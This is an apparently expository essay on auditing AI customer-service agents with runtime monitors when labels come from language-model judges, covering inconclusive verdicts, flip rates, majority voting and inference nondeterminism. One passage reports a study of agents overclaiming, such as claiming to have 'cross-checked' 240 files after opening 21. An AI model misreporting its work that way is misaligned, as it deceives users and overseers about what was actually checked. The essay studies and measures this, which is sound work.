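If having someone read a conversation costs $5 and missing a violation costs $50, reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 10%. Someone should therefore read the refund conversation, where the chance is 19%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the auditor should accuse the company only when the chance is above 90%. The 50% cutoff in the video search would suit neither decision, because it is right only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

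The probability can also guide how people spend their time. In *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues describe a live system that estimates which of its monitors are most likely to report a violation soon and uses these estimates to control how much each one observes. An auditor with time to read 50 conversations out of 10,000 could start with the ones most likely to contain a violation.

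But results near a cutoff are fragile. In *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ma, Stankovic and colleagues (2020) counted how many ten-hour stretches of traffic data always stayed below a limit. Raising the limit from 50 to 51 increased the count from 1,241 to 1,359, or almost 10%. They therefore checked whether all or only some of the values within a confidence range satisfy the rule, which resembles reasoning about sets of possible traces.

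The refund has the same difficulty. Almost all of the range from 9% to 31% is above 10%, so the decision to read the conversation is fairly secure. With a cutoff of 20%, the decision would depend on which error rates the auditor picked from the confidence intervals, so the company and the customer could each pick rates that favored them.

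## The case for reporting an inconclusive verdict

An auditor without reliable error rates can still reach an exact result about the refund. They can mark whether step 2 accepts the fee as unknown and check whether the verdict depends on that label, instead of estimating how likely acceptance is.

### Trying every completion

A completion replaces every unknown label in a trace with "yes" or "no". The auditor runs the ordinary monitor on each completion and reports a verdict v only if they all agree:

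V(φ, c) = v for every completion c

If they don't, the auditor reports "inconclusive".

If the label for step 2 is unknown, the refund example has two possible completions. The monitor returns "satisfied" if the label is "yes" and "violated" if it is "no", so the verdict is inconclusive. The label is pivotal, meaning that reversing it alone changes the verdict.

If the third message had been "Yes, I accept the fee", both completions would reach the accepted state before the refund call, so the verdict would be "satisfied" whatever the customer meant at step 2.

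"Inconclusive" here differs from "not yet decided". The refund log is closed, so no later event can settle the verdict, but someone might settle it by reading step 2.

Reversing the doubtful labels one at a time isn't enough. If steps 2 and 3 are both doubtful and the labeler answered "yes" to both, reversing either one leaves the verdict at "satisfied". Reversing both changes it to "violated". The auditor therefore has to consider combinations, and 20 unknown labels have more than a million. For the refund rule, the software can avoid listing them by keeping track of every state the monitor could be in:

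| After step | Possible states if step 3 is "no" | Possible states if step 3 is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not yet accepted | not yet accepted |
| 2 (unknown) | not yet accepted, accepted | not yet accepted, accepted |
| 3 | not yet accepted, accepted | accepted |
| 4 (refund call) | violated, accepted | accepted |
| Result | inconclusive | satisfied |

Researchers already use this approach for monitors that can't observe everything. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor that returns "true" or "false" only if every execution compatible with the observations gives that answer. Taleb, Khoury and Hallé, in *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, replace uncertain events with sets of possible events and give an algorithm for adapting an ordinary monitor to these sets. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), the monitor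 can't tell certain events apart. A similar difficulty arises at step 2, where a customer who agreed and one who had stopped reading could have typed the same five words.

### What step-by-step evaluation misses

A simpler method adds "unknown" as a third truth value and evaluates the formula one operator at a time. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) gives the usual rules, called Kleene's strong logic. With the values ordered false < unknown < true, "and" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown as it is. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) also computes three-valued results from the parts of the formula, for monitors with partial knowledge of a trace.

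The calculation takes little compute, but it can lose information. If p is unknown, "not p" is unknown too, so the calculation gives "unknown" for "p or not p", even though that statement is true whether p is true or false. This happens because the calculation doesn't track that both unknowns depend on the same p.

Step-by-step evaluation gives the right answer in both versions of the refund example, because the formula never combines "accepted" with "not accepted". But suppose the shop also requires the agent to send a receipt if the customer's reply accepts the fee and a notice if it doesn't:

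(accepted → receipt) and (not accepted → notice)

If the agent sent neither, it broke this rule whatever the reply meant. Evaluating the rule step by step gives "unknown" for each half and so "unknown" for the whole. The company therefore avoids being found in violation, even though establishing the violation requires no judgment about the customer's words.

Simplifying a formula before evaluating it can prevent some unnecessary "unknown" verdicts. *Formal Specification and Integration of Distributed Security Policies* (2016) gives the example "x and (not x and y)", which is false even when x and y are both unknown, because it can be regrouped as "(x and not x) and y". A program that evaluated the original formula one operator at a time would return "unknown".

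The same problem affects verdicts on unfinished traces. "The customer eventually pays" and "the customer never pays" may both be undecided, although one of them must be true. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) reports that these three-valued verdicts can be built up from a formula's parts if each part has a set of traces, which preserves the connections between the parts. An earlier claim that this is impossible is true, according to the paper, only if each part has a single truth value.

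### Symbolic monitoring and assumptions

Symbolic monitoring keeps those connections by giving each unknown value a name and calculating with the name. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, illustrate it with a monitor that checks whether a processor's last three load readings add up to 15 or less. The first reading, x, is missing, but it must be between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7.

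After the third reading, the total is x + 9. To update it, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts x, which has dropped out of the window:

(x + 9) + 7 − x = 16

The limit is broken whatever x was. A monitor that stores only ranges adds 7 to a total between 10 and 14, then subtracts a value between 1 and 5. It gets a range of 12 to 20 and can't determine whether the limit is broken, because it has no record that the value it subtracts is the one it added earlier.

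For yes-or-no rules, the software turns the formula and the known labels into equations. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then checks whether any values of the unknowns would make the rule true and whether any would make it false. If only one outcome is possible, that is the verdict. In the refund example, the outcome depends only on the unknown label at step 2, so both outcomes are possible.

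The equations could grow with every new unknown, so Kallwies and colleagues remove details that no longer matter. When all the values are yes or no, the software lists the combinations still possible for the current values and rewrites them with a few new variables. They prove that this loses no conclusions about the current step, and that the software's memory use doesn't grow with the length of the trace. A refund monitor would only have to remember whether an acceptance of the fee is possible or certain, not which of 50 vague messages might have accepted it. For rules that combine yes-or-no values with arithmetic, they show that no such lossless method exists in general. Their approximation for those rules never gives a wrong verdict but may return "unknown" unnecessarily.

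The auditor can also rule out completions by adding assumptions. For example, the auditor might assume that nobody can accept a fee before the agent has mentioned it. If the log shows that the agent first mentioned the fee after step 2, step 2 can't be an acceptance. The only remaining completion has no acceptance, so the verdict is "violated".

Kallwies and colleagues tested their monitor on emissions data from two car trips. When some readings were entirely unknown, it couldn't reach a verdict without assumptions. Once they assumed that values such as speed and altitude change only slightly between readings, it gave the correct verdict with up to 4% of the readings unknown. In a second test, on heart recordings, their monitor returned "unknown" around gaps in the data and then recovered, while a monitor using ranges never recovered after the first gap.

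These results may not carry over well to conversations, because there are probably fewer safe assumptions to make about customers than about cars. A car's altitude can't jump by a kilometer in a second, but a customer can go from refusing a fee to accepting it in one message. A bad assumption can also determine the verdict by itself. If a company assumes its agent never issues a refund without consent, every inconclusive refund becomes "satisfied", because the company has assumed that its agent follows the rule.

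### One wrong label anywhere

So far, the auditor has known which labels are doubtful. But an error that nobody has noticed could also change the verdict.

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) introduces a logic called EDMon for questions like this. It extends LTL with operations that change a trace, such as losing a step or swapping two neighboring steps. The relevant operation here is corruption, written cor, which replaces everything recorded at one step with something else. The formula ⟨cor⟩A is true of a trace if changing at most one step can make A true.

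In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister define a rule as immune to corruption if changing a step never changes the rule's verdict. EDMon expresses this definition as a set of formulas, so researchers can prove results about immunity within the logic. Ferguson and colleagues also used their framework to find mistakes in the earlier work, including a theorem that is false as written.

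They prove that a rule immune to one corruption is immune to any number of them, because if no single change can affect the verdict, no series of single changes can. Such a series can turn any trace into any other trace of the same length, and they use this to show that an immune rule must give the same verdict on every finite trace. The invoice rule is immune because its three-valued verdict is always "not yet decided", but that verdict doesn't help an auditor. The refund rule isn't immune, and neither is any other rule whose verdict differs between good and bad behavior.

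An auditor can still ask whether the verdict on a particular trace would survive a limited number of errors. Ferguson and colleagues prove that

⟨corˡ⟩ F^(≥k+l) accepted → F^(≥k) accepted

Here F^(≥k) means "at least k times", and corˡ allows corruption at up to l steps. In words, if the record shows k + l acceptances and at most l steps are wrong, then at least k of the acceptances were real. The paper also proves that k + l is the lowest count that guarantees this.

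The same counting works for the messages before a refund, as long as code has reliably identified the refund call. The refund example has one recorded acceptance, so one wrong label is enough to overturn the "satisfied" verdict. With a second recorded acceptance before the refund, the verdict would hold even if any one label were wrong.

A "violated" verdict is much harder to protect against labeling errors. If the labeler answers "no" for every message before a refund, one missed acceptance makes the verdict wrong. Extra "no" labels don't help, because each is another message where the labeler could have missed an acceptance. An auditor who allows for even one unnoticed error can therefore confirm many compliant refunds but can rarely confirm a violation without having a person read the conversation.

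### Too many inconclusive verdicts

A monitor sometimes has no better option than to answer "inconclusive", though a company that pays for an audit may reasonably complain if it keeps getting that answer. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) show why in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*. They consider rules that depend on events from several machines, where an attacker can block messages. In one run, an event completes a violation but the attacker blocks the report of it. In another, the event never happens. The monitor receives the same messages in both runs, so any definite answer is wrong in one of them. A monitor that has to answer by a deadline and must never be wrong therefore needs "inconclusive" as a third verdict.

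Their proof is about missing events, and they assume that the events that arrive are genuine. But the ambiguous reply at step 2 puts an auditor in the same position as a missing event would.

A monitor that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong, so Kekatos and colleagues also require the monitor to return the correct verdict within a limited time whenever no evidence is missing. An auditor should similarly reach a verdict whenever the clear labels are enough to settle it.

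How often the verdict is inconclusive depends on the conversation. Suppose each message independently has a 5% chance of being doubtful, and a customer sends 20 messages before a refund. If one of them clearly accepts the fee, the verdict is "satisfied" however many others are doubtful. If none does, the verdict is inconclusive when at least one message is doubtful, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

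The inconclusive results are therefore concentrated among refunds without clear consent, the ones the audit most needs to examine. If the company counted "inconclusive" as a pass, it would benefit from an agent that asks vague questions and gets vague replies. The audit report should list these refunds separately, and a person should read the doubtful messages, which would average only one per conversation in this example. If that person can't tell what the customer meant either, "inconclusive" is the right final answer.

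An inconclusive verdict also doesn't show how much doubt there is, so an auditor with limited time may still want probabilities to decide which refunds to review first.

### Deciding which labels are doubtful

Someone has to choose which labels to mark as unknown, and critics can fairly say that this brings back the threshold the method was supposed to avoid. In the sample record for step 2, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.61. The verdict on the refund is therefore "satisfied" if the auditor sets the cutoff at 0.6, but inconclusive if the cutoff is 0.9. An auditor who instead marks labels as doubtful when repeated runs disagree still has to choose how many runs to make and how much disagreement to allow.

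The threshold causes less harm here than in an ordinary yes-or-no verdict. Suppose the labeler answers "yes" to step 2 in 70% of calls and always answers "no" to steps 1 and 3. If two auditors each label the trace once, there is a 42% chance that one reports "satisfied" and the other "violated". If each auditor instead labels every message five times and marks a label as unknown unless all five answers match, the chance of contradictory verdicts falls below 0.1%. The auditors still report different results 28% of the time, but almost always because one reports "inconclusive", which is not an accusation.

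An auditor can also report the result at several cutoffs to show how much the choice of cutoff matters. For the refund with a clear acceptance at step 3, marking step 2 as unknown does not change the verdict. For the original refund, the company and the customer can see that they disagree only about whether 0.61 is high enough.

The more serious weakness is that this method accepts every label it doesn't mark as unknown, including the labeler's confident mistakes. The counting result from EDMon covers unmarked errors, but the auditor has to assume a maximum number of them, which is another threshold. If a labeler wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of 400 messages, it produces four false acceptances on average. To be sure of one real acceptance despite four false ones, the auditor would need five recorded acceptances of the same fee, which few customers would give.

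## How often repeated labeling changes the verdict

How much probabilities, inconclusive verdicts or reruns help an auditor depends on how often a labeler changes its answer to the same input. The 70% "yes" rate at step 2 of the refund example is invented. If real labelers gave the same answer 9,999 times in 10,000, one rerun would be enough.

Most available measurements are of language models that grade chatbots. The model, usually called a judge, reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Researchers send it exactly the same text again and count how often its decision changes. They call this the flip rate, but calculate it in different ways.

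Ayyagari had judges repeat each comparison ten times and defines the flip rate as the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs that disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as the share of runs that disagree with the majority. Over many runs of a labeler that answers "yes" with probability p, Ayyagari's measure approaches 2p(1 − p), while Yagubyan's approaches the smaller of p and 1 − p. At step 2 of the refund example, Ayyagari's flip rate would be 42% and Yagubyan's 30%.

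Ayyagari's figure can be up to twice Yagubyan's for the same labeler, so the two aren't directly comparable. Ayyagari's definition suits an audit better because the recorded label comes from a single run, and the auditor wants to know how likely another run is to contradict it.

### Four judges at temperature zero

Ayyagari used four judge models, all through Google's cloud platform, and set the temperature to zero. Each judge's reported version stayed the same throughout. The chatbots' answers came from a single earlier run, so only the judges could vary. On Arena-Hard, one of three benchmarks, each judge compared ten chatbots with a fixed reference model on 500 prompts, and did all 5,000 comparisons ten times.

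| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

In the MT-Bench column, a flip has a slightly different meaning. Judges score one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and a flip occurs when the lead between two chatbots changes.

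On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 flipped about 40 times as often as Haiku 4.5. Some of that gap could come from caching, where a provider answers a repeated request with a stored response. Ayyagari did not prevent this and therefore treats every rate as a lower bound. An auditor should turn caching off before rerunning a labeler, because identical answers may otherwise be copies of one stored response. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform accepts, and a larger one might have raised or lowered its flip rate.

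The 5% average disagreement comes entirely from a small share of the comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, a random pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Usually more than one of the ten runs gave the less common verdict, and half of these comparisons split seven to three or more evenly.

"Fine, whatever, just do it" probably belongs to the minority of cases whose labels change when the labeler is run again, and so do many of the refunds that customers complain about. A company that measures its labeler's flip rate on ordinary conversations will get a low figure that understates the rate for disputed cases.

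Although individual verdicts flipped, Gemini's rankings hardly changed. Its top one, top three and top five chatbots were the same in every run, and no chatbot went from beating the reference model to losing to it. Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable, and its top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Rankings are more stable than individual verdicts because each chatbot's score averages hundreds of them. That averaging doesn't help when a customer disputes one refund, because the dispute depends on a single verdict.

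Ayyagari proposes that published rankings use at least five reruns and report both a confidence interval for the flip rate and the share of items on which the judge's verdict ever changed.

### Lowering the temperature

Yagubyan tested two older OpenAI models as judges on 29 questions. Each question had two answers chosen to be close in quality, which makes verdicts more likely to flip. The judges compared each pair 50 times at temperature one, OpenAI's default, and ten times at temperature zero. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

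Here too, a few questions accounted for most of the flips. At temperature one, the two judges' median flip rates were only 4% and 6%, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature zero, perhaps because of how providers batch and route requests. A company therefore can't assume that a judge set to temperature zero will give the same verdict each time on a close call.

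The size of the drop is uncertain. Yagubyan varied which answer came first from run to run, so some flips may reflect the order of the answers. There were also fewer runs at temperature zero, which makes a judge look a little more consistent than it is. When a judge is evenly divided, the less common verdict averages about 44% of 50 runs but only 38% of ten.

Some published figures are much higher because they include the effect of answer order. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in their preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. But they ask about each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, so the figure combines chance with a preference for one position. That preference can't affect a labeler deciding whether a single message accepts a fee. When Feng and colleagues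 repeated their whole evaluation ten times with a small Qwen model, the standard deviation of its average inconsistency score was only about 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Yes-or-no labels and agent logs

Labels for whether a customer accepted a fee should flip less often on average than these preferences between answers do. In most messages, the customer plainly doesn't accept anything. A preference is harder to settle when both answers are good, because neither may be better.

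Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested two-way verdicts such as "harmful" and "not harmful". Twelve models, each with three prompts, judged 534 items five times at temperature zero. The least stable combination of model and prompt had a percent agreement of 95.54%. Its flip rate was therefore about 4.5%, if percent agreement has its usual meaning of the share of pairs of runs that agree. The prompt made almost no difference to consistency, and some small models, such as Gemma 2 9B, were more consistent than GPT-4o.

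Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, come closer to an audit. They asked agents to review sets of files, then used code to find which files each agent hadn't opened. For the 774 runs with unopened files, Claude Opus 4.8 used the agent's final message and report and the list of files to label whether the agent had disclosed this, didn't mention it or claimed to have read everything.

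Each of the 774 runs received eight verdicts on identical input. All eight agreed for 705 runs (91.1%). A single verdict differed from that run's most common verdict about 2.3% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate between 2.3% and 4.6% by Ayyagari's definition.

In 43 of the 69 runs with mixed verdicts, the verdicts split mainly over whether the agent had claimed a complete review or only failed to mention the gap. This can be hard to decide. For example, one agent wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 files after opening 21 of them, and readers could disagree about whether "cross-checked" means "read". The judge classed this as only failing to mention the gap.

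Repeated labeling barely changed the overall results. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user was 80.4% in the published results and averaged 81.1% when Smyth and colleagues resampled the repeated verdicts. But about 21 of the 774 published verdicts differed from the majority of eight verdicts on the same item.

The judge in that study didn't see the agent's log. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), judges read the logs of coding agents that had failed a task and picked the step with the first mistake. Each judge made three passes over the same 20 logs. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times on 19 logs, GPT-6.1 Sol on 15, GPT-5.5 on six and o3 on five. Twenty logs is a small sample, and picking one step out of dozens is harder than answering yes or no. But the two newest of these models were much steadier than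 the older two, and the flip rates from Ayyagari and Yagubyan also come from older models, so a company that uses a recent model as its labeler may see fewer flips than those studies found.

There appear to be no direct measurements of how often yes-or-no labels on customer messages or tool calls change when the labeling is repeated. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge agents' tool calls, lists a study of repeated runs as future work. A reasonable guess is that a few percent of ordinary yes-or-no labels would change, and the rate for unclear messages could easily be ten times higher.

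### From labels to verdicts

A flip rate of 1% sounds harmless, but its effect depends on the formula. Suppose a shop requires every message from its agent to be polite, which as a formula is G polite. The recorded labels are all "yes", so the verdict on the closed log is "satisfied". A rerun gives the same verdict only if it repeats every one of the n labels. If each label independently has a chance e of changing, then

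Pr[same verdict] = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a flip rate of 1% per label and 100 steps, a rerun has a 37% chance of repeating a no-violation verdict, so it will probably find a violation instead. A labeler as consistent as Haiku 4.5 was on Arena-Hard would repeat the verdict 88% of the time, and one that flips 4.5% of its labels would repeat it only 1% of the time.

Other formulas and other verdicts behave very differently. The table assumes 100 steps and a flip rate of 1%.

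| Rule | Recorded labels | Recorded verdict | Chance that a rerun gives the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| always p | 100 yes | satisfied | 37% |
| always p | 99 yes, 1 no | violated | 99.6% |
| eventually p | 100 no | violated | 37% |
| eventually p | 99 no, 1 yes | satisfied | 99.6% |
| eventually p | 97 no, 3 yes | satisfied | over 99.9% |

When three steps support "eventually p", the verdict changes only if all three labels change in the same rerun and no other label changes to "yes". The chance of that is less than one in a million.

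The 99.6% figure for a single "no" under "always p" is partly misleading. The original "no" changes to "yes" in 1% of reruns, but in 63% of those reruns at least one of the other 99 labels changes to "no". The verdict is still "violated", but for a different message. An auditor who compares only the verdicts would count this as a successful rerun, although the company would be defending the wrong message.

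For a conversation with one refund, the refund rule works like "eventually accepted" applied to the messages before the refund. A "violated" verdict is again the one more likely to change when the messages are relabeled. If there are 20 messages before the refund, all labeled "no", and the flip rate is 1%, the verdict stays the same in 82% of reruns.

The same arithmetic may help explain why o3 agreed with itself so rarely in the study by Shen and colleagues. If a judge labeled each of 30 steps as a mistake or not and reported the first mistake, and each label had a 1.5% chance of differing from its usual value, three passes would all name the usual step only about 26% of the time. The real judges read the whole log and give one answer, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that the final answer can change often even when each label rarely does.

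Applying one flip rate to every label is a simplification. Suppose labels behave like Gemini's Arena-Hard verdicts, with 12.5% of them unstable and flipping about 40% of the time. For "always p" over ten steps, the average chance of repeating "satisfied" is still about 60%, as the formula predicts from the average flip rate. But 26% of traces contain no unstable label and will get the same verdict every time, while the rest will repeat "satisfied" only 46% of the time on average. A company can use the average flip rate to estimate how many verdicts will change, but not which ones. If the unstable labels are concentrated in a few difficult conversations, more of the other verdicts will hold.

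### Finding the pivotal labels

An auditor can find every pivotal label, meaning one whose reversal alone changes the verdict, from the recorded labels:

1. Reverse one label.
2. Recheck the formula. If the verdict is different, mark the label as pivotal.
3. Restore the label and repeat with the next one.

In the refund example, the model labels the three steps no, yes and no. Reversing either the first label (yes, yes, no) or the third (no, yes, yes) leaves the verdict at "satisfied", so only the label for step 2 is pivotal.

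The search makes no model calls. A trace with 2,000 labels needs 2,000 rechecks, but software can avoid most of that work. It runs the monitor forward once and saves the state before each step. It then works backward from the end of the trace to find the verdict each possible state would lead to. To test a reversed label, it only has to look up the next state and the verdict that follows from it.

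When rerunning every label would take too many calls, it is best to start with the pivotal ones. This saves no calls when the verdict on "always p" is "satisfied", because every label is then pivotal.

The list of pivotal labels applies only to the recorded labels. If a rerun changes step 2 to "no", all three labels are "no", and steps 1 and 3 become pivotal too, because a "yes" at any step would change the verdict back to "satisfied".

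The search also misses labels that change the verdict only if they change together, such as those for two vague acceptances at steps 2 and 3. If the labeler answers "yes" to each of them 70% of the time and to the first message 5% of the time, a rerun has a 9% chance of labeling all three "no" and returning "violated". An auditor who stopped after finding no pivotal labels would miss this.

Testing every pair of 2,000 labels would take almost two million rechecks, and testing every group of three would take more than a billion. Computing the smallest number of reversals that changes the verdict is easier. As the software reads the trace, it stores the minimum number of reversals needed to reach each monitor state. In the original refund example, reaching "violated" takes one reversal, or two with the second acceptance. This method needs only one pass through the trace, but it doesn't show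 how likely those reversals are.

### Taking a majority of five

A company can also make its labels more stable by asking the labeler several times and using the most common answer. *AgentLTL* does this for a language-model judge that it compares with its own checks. The judge decides whether an agent's tool results support every claim in the agent's answer. It answers each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. The paper then averages the five answers and applies a cutoff of 0.5, which amounts to a majority vote when the answers are yes or no.

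For the refund example, suppose again that the labeler answers "yes" to the three messages at rates of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.05. With one answer per message, the chance of a reported violation is 27%, the result of the earlier calculation. With five answers, the majority at step 2 is "no" if the labeler says "yes" no more than twice:

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.163

The majority at each of steps 1 and 3 is "no" 99.9% of the time. The chance that all three majorities are "no", and the monitor reports a violation, is therefore 0.999 × 0.163 × 0.999, or about 16%.

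Taking the majority of five answers per message requires 15 calls instead of three and reduces the chance of a reported violation only modestly, from 27% to 16%. Two auditors who each did this would still reach opposite verdicts 27% of the time, compared with 39% if each asked once. Eleven answers per message would reduce the chance of a reported violation to 8%, and 21 would reduce it to about 3%.

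Voting only at step 2 gives 15%, slightly lower than voting at every step. The difference is not a real improvement, because with a single answer at steps 1 and 3, the labeler sometimes answers "yes" for a message it nearly always labels "no", which turns some violations into "satisfied".

Voting helps much more when rare flips are spread over many steps. For example, if a rule requires all 100 messages in a trace to be polite, and the labeler calls each one polite 99% of the time, a single run labels them all polite only 37% of the time. Taking the majority of five labels for each message raises this to 99.9%. Voting helps least when the labeler is almost evenly split. If it answers "yes" to a message 55% of the time, the majority of five answers is "no" 41% of the time, only slightly less than the 45% for a single answer.

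Yagubyan's data show the same pattern. One run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average. Three runs were enough for about 90%, and 11 for 95%. But on the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 didn't reach 95%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the smaller samples came from the same 50 runs used to determine the majority verdict.

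The calculations assume that the five answers are independent. If the provider returns a cached response, the company is counting one answer five times. A temperature of zero can have a similar effect, since the model may produce the same output each time. And voting only makes the labeler's usual answer more likely, whether or not it is right.

The company should store all five answers as well as the majority, because the majority alone doesn't show an auditor when the answers were split. With all five, the auditor can have a person read the messages that produced a split. At step 2, the five answers will differ 83% of the time, and they will split three to two 44% of the time.

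## Whether the same labeler can be run again later

A rerun tests the company's labeler only if the auditor can still run that labeler. The same prompt, model name and settings aren't always enough, because the provider's servers may do the arithmetic in a different order, or the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same label

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible token for that position. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. The same message should then get the same label every time, but some verdicts from Ayyagari's judges still changed at this setting.

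Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for "Yes" is the sum of 100, 0.4 and −99.5:

(100 + 0.4) − 99.5 = 100 − 99.5 = 0.5

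(100 − 99.5) + 0.4 = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9

In the first line, the computer rounds 100.4 to 100. If the score for "No" is 0.7, the labeler answers "No" with the first order and "Yes" with the second, even though the message, prompt and model are the same.

Real models add up thousands of numbers and usually round more finely, so their scores tend to move much less than this. Rounding therefore changes a label only when the two scores are almost equal. In the sample record for step 2 of the refund example, "Yes" has a probability of 0.61 and "No" has 0.38, a gap that is probably too wide for rounding to close.

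Thinking Machines Lab points out that a graphics chip (GPU) can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result. For language models, it therefore rejects the common explanation that the order of addition changes because a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish.

Scores can differ between runs mainly because the server's load changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Each part of the chip can add up one request's numbers by itself when the batch is large, but with a small batch it may be faster for several parts to split one sum and combine their subtotals, which changes the order of addition. An auditor who reruns a message at three in the morning may therefore get a slightly different score from the one the company got on a busy afternoon.

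Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". More differences followed, and the most common answer appeared 78 times.

When a labeler answers "yes" or "no" immediately, rounding differences between runs can change the label only if the two answers are nearly tied. If it writes out its reasoning first, it makes hundreds of word choices that could be that close, and a small change early on could lead to a different label. Short answers are easier to repeat, although reasoning first may make the labels more accurate.

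Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many subnetworks (called experts), have another source of variation. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that the experts a token uses can depend on the other requests in the batch, partly because experts have limited capacity. A different type of GPU or a new version of the server software can also change the order in which numbers are added. Ayyagari suspects all of these mechanisms but did not test which ones made the judges' verdicts flip.

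### Fixing the order of addition

Engineers can remove the effect of traffic by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation in which a model adds up many numbers, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical.

The main drawback is speed. In a separate test with a smaller model, the ordinary server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the ordinary server.

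LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, reduced the average slowdown from deterministic mode to about 34%. In one test, 50 trials of the same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in ordinary mode and only one in deterministic mode. Users can also set a seed for each request, a number that determines the random draws, so that the same seed and prompt give the same answer even above temperature zero. At publication in September 2025, deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models.

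vLLM, another open-source server, now supports some of them. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its documentation for this mode, lists dozens of tested models, including the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation required recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs, while the current one also covers older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. The feature is still in beta, and the documentation warns that it may slow the server down but doesn't estimate by how much.

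Turning this mode on may not make the labeler repeatable. Yang, In and Zhang reported in *Batch-invariance* (December 2025) that none of the small models they tried with vLLM's first version of the mode was batch-invariant, though they hadn't tested the exact model vLLM's developers had used. In *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, monishver11 describes a vLLM test that sometimes failed on one type of GPU with the mode on but passed on other hardware. The auditor can check by sending the disputed prompt alone, then with 10 other requests, then with 100, and comparing the outputs.

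The slowdown matters less for a labeler than for an agent, since no customer has to wait for an audit. A company could use the deterministic mode for labeling and leave its agent in the faster mode.

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same result on a different GPU type or software version. The label record should therefore also include the GPU type, the number of GPUs that shared the model, the server version and whether deterministic mode was on.

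A repeatable label can also look more certain than it is. Suppose the labeler returned "yes" at step 2 with a stored seed. In deterministic mode, 20 reruns with that seed will all return "yes", even though about 38% of other seeds would return "no". To find out how close the decision was, the auditor has to change the seed or read the token probabilities.

### When the model changes or disappears

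None of these fixes helps if the auditor can't get the model. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro model but couldn't, because Google's cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. The platform also retired some of the chatbots Ayyagari had meant to rank, so Ayyagari used the nearest available successors. That substitution is reasonable in a benchmark of current chatbots, but in an audit it would mean relabeling the traces with a different model instead of rerunning the original labeler.

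A request to a withdrawn model produces an error message, but an alias may keep working after the model behind it has changed. An alias is a general name, such as "labeler-large", that the provider can point to a new version. Ayyagari called the judges by alias and relied on the version the server reported. An auditor who returns a year later may get labels from a newer model without warning, so they should compare the reported version with the recorded one before rerunning anything.

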